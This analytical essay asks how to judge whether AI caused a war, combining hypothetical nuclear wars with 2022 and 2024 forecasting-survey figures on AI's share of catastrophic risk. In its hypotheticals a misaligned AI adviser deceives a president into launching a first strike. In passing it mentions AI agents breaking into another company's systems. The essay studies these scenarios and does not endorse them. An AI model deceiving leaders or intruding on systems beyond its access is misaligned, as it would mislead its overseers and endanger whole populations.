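The simplest test of whether AI caused a war is whether the war would have happened without it. A second test is whether AI made the war more likely. The strictest test is whether AI was the last decisive cause, meaning that nobody who understood the situation freely chose war afterwards.

Four hypothetical wars each end in a nuclear exchange. In the first, a misaligned AI adviser falsely tells a president that an enemy is about to attack, and he fires first. In the second, AI warning software mistakes a burning pipeline for a missile, and a president launches on the warning. The third is the imagined war in which Brecia bombs Arden's data centres because it fears Arden's lead in AI. In the fourth, two countries fight over a border, as they would have without AI, and both use it to plan air strikes and move supplies.

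| War | Would not have happened without AI | AI made it more likely | AI was the last decisive cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned adviser deceives a leader | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| A warning system malfunctions | Yes | Depends on the system it replaced | Arguably |
| States fight over AI | Yes, unless they would have fought over something else | Probably | No |
| An ordinary war is planned with AI tools | No | Perhaps slightly | No |

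All four wars are AI-linked, because AI contributed to each. Only the war that the adviser provoked is AI-caused, since the warning software merely malfunctioned and the AI systems in the other two wars did what their operators wanted. Historians who agree on the facts could therefore attribute either one war or all four to AI.

The two "arguably" verdicts depend on how to treat a person who acts on false information. The president made the last decision in both cases, since he gave the order. But if a guide tells a driver that a collapsed bridge is safe and the driver chooses to cross, most people would blame the guide, because the driver did not know what he was choosing. By the same reasoning, the adviser is the decisive cause of the war it provoked. The warning software is also the decisive cause in its case, unless officers ignored a radar screen that showed no missiles. Their carelessness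 would then matter more because it came later.

The first test can miss real causes. If a hacker and a misaligned system each sent a false warning, and either warning would have been enough to start the war, removing only one of them would not have prevented it, so the test would count neither as a cause. The test can also include too much. The war between Arden and Brecia would not have happened without electricity, yet people don't consider electricity a leading cause of war.

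The second test requires comparing AI systems with whatever people would have used instead. Suppose the old warning systems would bring a 2% chance of an accidental nuclear war this century, and the AI systems that replace them would bring a 1% chance. Any accidental war would then be AI-linked, so AI's share of the risk would rise from zero to 100% even though the risk had halved.

Kempkey and colleagues make a related distinction in their study of three ways smaller wars could draw in the great powers. They describe AI as "constitutive rather than contributory" in only one, in which countries test AI weapons in small wars and so speed up an arms race. In the other two, great powers back opposite sides in a small war, or their relations gradually sour over many small wars. Both happened long before AI, though AI could add to the pressure and weaken the restraints.

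### What the 2022 forecasts imply about AI's share

The medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament are a rough starting point. The superforecasters put the total risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9.05%, the risk from AI at 2.13% (about 24% of the total), and the risk from nuclear weapons at 4%.

AI-linked disasters would make up more than half of the total only if they accounted for more than 4.525 percentage points. The estimate for AI itself is 2.13 points. If the rest came from nuclear war, about 2.4 of the 4 nuclear points, or 60%, would have to be AI-linked.

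"The main kind of catastrophe" could also mean the largest single kind, which is a much easier standard to meet. Reclassifying a nuclear war as AI-linked raises the AI-linked total and lowers the total for the remaining nuclear wars. AI-linked disasters would become the larger group once more than about 23% of the nuclear risk was AI-linked, since at that share both totals would be roughly 3.07 points.

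These results are less precise than they look, because adding or dividing medians can give a different answer from taking the median of each forecaster's own sum or ratio. For example, three forecasters might put the risk from AI at 1%, 2% and 6%, and the nuclear risk at 6%, 1% and 4%, respectively. The medians are 2% for AI, 4% for nuclear weapons and 7% for the two combined. Dividing 2 by 7 suggests that AI makes up 29% of the danger, but the forecasters' own estimates imply shares of 14%, 67% and 60%, so the typical forecaster believes that AI accounts for most of it. The tournament's 24% could be too high or too low for the same reason.

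The categories may also overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about "incidents involving nuclear weapons", which would include a war that an AI system provoked, and some forecasters may have counted such a war under AI too. If they counted half a percentage point in both categories and the total stayed the same, 72% of the nuclear risk would have to be AI-linked for AI-linked disasters to make up half of the total.

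Counting AI-linked biological risk makes the pessimists' claim easier to satisfy. AI and nuclear weapons together account for 6.13 points, which leaves about 2.9 for disease and everything else. Suppose engineered disease accounts for one of those points. The share of nuclear risk that must be AI-linked for a majority then falls from 60% to 47% if half of the engineered disease risk is AI-linked, and to 35% if all of it is.

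It is unclear how much of the biological risk AI would affect. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning will probably increase the number of terrorist attacks and the proportion that succeed, but that the practical difficulty of carrying out an attack limits how many people it kills. They add that the effect could be much larger for biological attacks. As they point out, these judgements are only about the direction of the effect, so nobody can convert them into a percentage. Some forecasters may also have included AI-designed diseases in their estimates for AI, which would cause the same double counting as with nuclear war.

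The median AI expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12%, and the median nuclear expert put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%. On these figures, AI would account for most of the total risk even if no nuclear war were counted as AI-linked, provided all other risks came to less than 4%. But the two groups were each judging their own field, so the combined figures may not match what any one person believed.

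### Nuclear forecasts since 2022

Some results from the largest later study are relevant, although it did not cover what share of nuclear risk involves AI. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear policy experts and 41 superforecasters between March and August 2024. They asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% for experts, 1% for superforecasters and 10% for a sample of the American public.

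The superforecasters' 2024 answer is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050. At that yearly rate, the chance over the 21 years to 2045 would be about 1.3%. The 2024 figure was lower, even though the event would need to kill only about an eightieth as many people. The panels were different, and the nuclear risk had not obviously fallen in between. If estimates of the nuclear risk can vary this much, a calculated share of 24% or 32% is a rough guide at best.

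The study's most relevant question was about a possible agreement in which the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China would write a common framework for judging the risks of AI in NC3. The framework would cover how often a model made mistakes, how well people could understand it, how well aligned it was and how much it did by itself. The five countries would then suspend only the uses they considered high-risk.

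The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. Nobody in either group expected it to increase the risk. Experts gave it a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and superforecasters gave it 9%.

Williams and colleagues told participants to consider only what the agreement itself would cause, and to ignore what it might reveal about relations between the five countries. The answers are therefore a rough estimate of how much nuclear risk would disappear without the most dangerous uses of AI in NC3, which is the first of the three tests. The experts' 20% of the tournament's 4 points is 0.8 points. Adding that to AI's 2.13 brings AI-linked disasters to about 32% of the total, while the superforecasters' 7% brings them to about 27%. Both shares are far below half, though the experts' 20% is close to the 23% at which AI-linked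 disasters would become the largest single kind of catastrophe.

This method probably undercounts AI-linked wars, because the agreement would not bind India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea and would not stop states from fighting over AI or using it in a conventional war that later went nuclear. The method could also overcount them, because five governments that had agreed on anything about their command systems might understand each other better in a crisis unrelated to AI.

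A broader count would include every nuclear war between China and the United States, on the theory that competition over AI and chips would contribute to any such war. Experts who specialised in the two countries gave a 15% chance that the pair would be the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe if one happened, and the other experts gave 10%. Adding the full 15% brings AI-linked disasters to about 39% of the total, which would make them the largest single kind but not the majority.

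Other answers in the same study imply a higher figure. Experts asked about Taiwan, most of whom had chosen another region as their speciality, gave a median 25% chance that China would invade by 2030. Their median estimate was that an invasion would multiply the nuclear risk by about 2.3. If both medians are right, 58% of the nuclear risk lies in futures where China has invaded. Unrelated wars would account for some of that, but probably not enough to bring it down to 15%. Someone who regarded a war over Taiwan as a war over AI hardware could use these answers to argue that AI-linked disasters are already close to a majority.

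### How the forecasters classified nuclear detonations

Williams and colleagues also asked about three kinds of non-test nuclear detonation. They called a detonation accidental if safeguards failed and no leader had ordered it, inadvertent if a government fired because it wrongly believed it was under attack, and deliberate if a government attacked on the basis of accurate information.

Experts gave an inadvertent detonation a 1.3% chance by 2030 and a deliberate one 1%. Superforecasters gave 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively. The difference matters for AI because false warnings, whether from a malfunction or a misaligned system, lead to inadvertent launches. Experts, who think mistaken launches are about as likely as intended ones, have much more reason to worry about warning software than superforecasters, who think they are a fifth as likely.

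The definitions leave out one of the most worrying cases, in which a misaligned AI adviser persuades a president that an enemy will attack next week, and he strikes first. The launch is not inadvertent, because he does not believe he is already under attack, and it is not deliberate, because he is not acting on accurate information. The study's detailed rules would still count it as deliberate unless the government admitted a mistake, so a later survey of such wars could miss AI's part in them.

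Some of the results cast doubt on Oliver Guest's view that weaker second-strike forces would account for nearly half of the nuclear risk added by narrow AI. The experts in 2024 gave a 25% chance that better tracking would make missile submarines significantly less reliable by 2030, but the median expert thought this would raise the risk of catastrophe by a tenth at most. His view still has some support, because a quarter of the experts thought it would at least double the risk.

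The median participant in both groups also thought that declarations of human control over nuclear launches would not change the risk. Experts gave a 37.5% chance that every state that openly has nuclear weapons would make such a declaration by 2030, and superforecasters gave 6%. By July 2026, all of these states except North Korea had made some kind of statement, although a strict judge might not accept Russia's wording. The superforecasters seem to have underestimated how readily governments would make these promises, but they could still be right that the promises would achieve little.

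Most participants worked in universities and think tanks, and few came from Russia, China or the Koreas. They answered in 2024, before Strategic Command called AI integral to its mission and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their estimates of how much nuclear risk depends on AI might well be higher now.

### When a rising share would mean more danger

Optimists can accept that AI-linked disasters will become common without concluding much about AI. As carmakers fitted airbags to more cars, a growing share of crash deaths occurred in cars with airbags, even though airbags save lives. If every army, hospital and power company uses AI, nearly every disaster will involve it somehow. The border war in the table would count as AI-linked, although the two countries would have fought without AI. On this view, the pessimists' prediction is true almost by definition and gives no information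 about misalignment.

Evidence also suggests that the danger of war can rise for other reasons. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Participants in the 2024 nuclear study mostly explained their high estimates by pointing to fighting between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control, as well as new military technology.

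Pessimists reasonably reply that some of the new disasters would have no older equivalent. Before AI, no adviser could have worked for several governments at once and misled all of them in the same way. A faulty warning computer in 1980 did not try to break into other networks. Nor did leaders fear that a rival's software might leave them permanently defenceless within a year. If AI adds dangers like these while the old ones remain, AI's rising share of disasters would reflect a real increase in risk.

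Kempkey and colleagues trace routes from small wars to great-power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI, and warn that the spread of AI may drive several of them at once. Adding up the risks separately could then count the same cause more than once, but it could also understate the danger, because the routes might reinforce one another.

The AI-linked share of total risk is not enough to settle which side is right. The superforecasters put the total at 9.05%. If AI spread into armed forces until 3 points of existing nuclear risk became AI-linked, without making war any more likely, AI-linked disasters would make up 57% of the total. The pessimists' prediction would then come true, though the world would be no more dangerous. If the old nuclear risks instead stayed free of AI, but AI created 3 points of entirely new risk, the total would rise by a third, to about 12%. AI-linked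 disasters would make up only 43% of that total, so the pessimists' prediction would fail even though the world had become more dangerous.

Anyone deciding what to do about nuclear risk would therefore learn more from an estimate of how much that risk would fall without a particular use of AI. Experts in the 2024 study thought that a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, slightly more than the agreement on AI in NC3 would. The network would help in many of the same situations, since a president who had received a false report could call the other side before acting on it.
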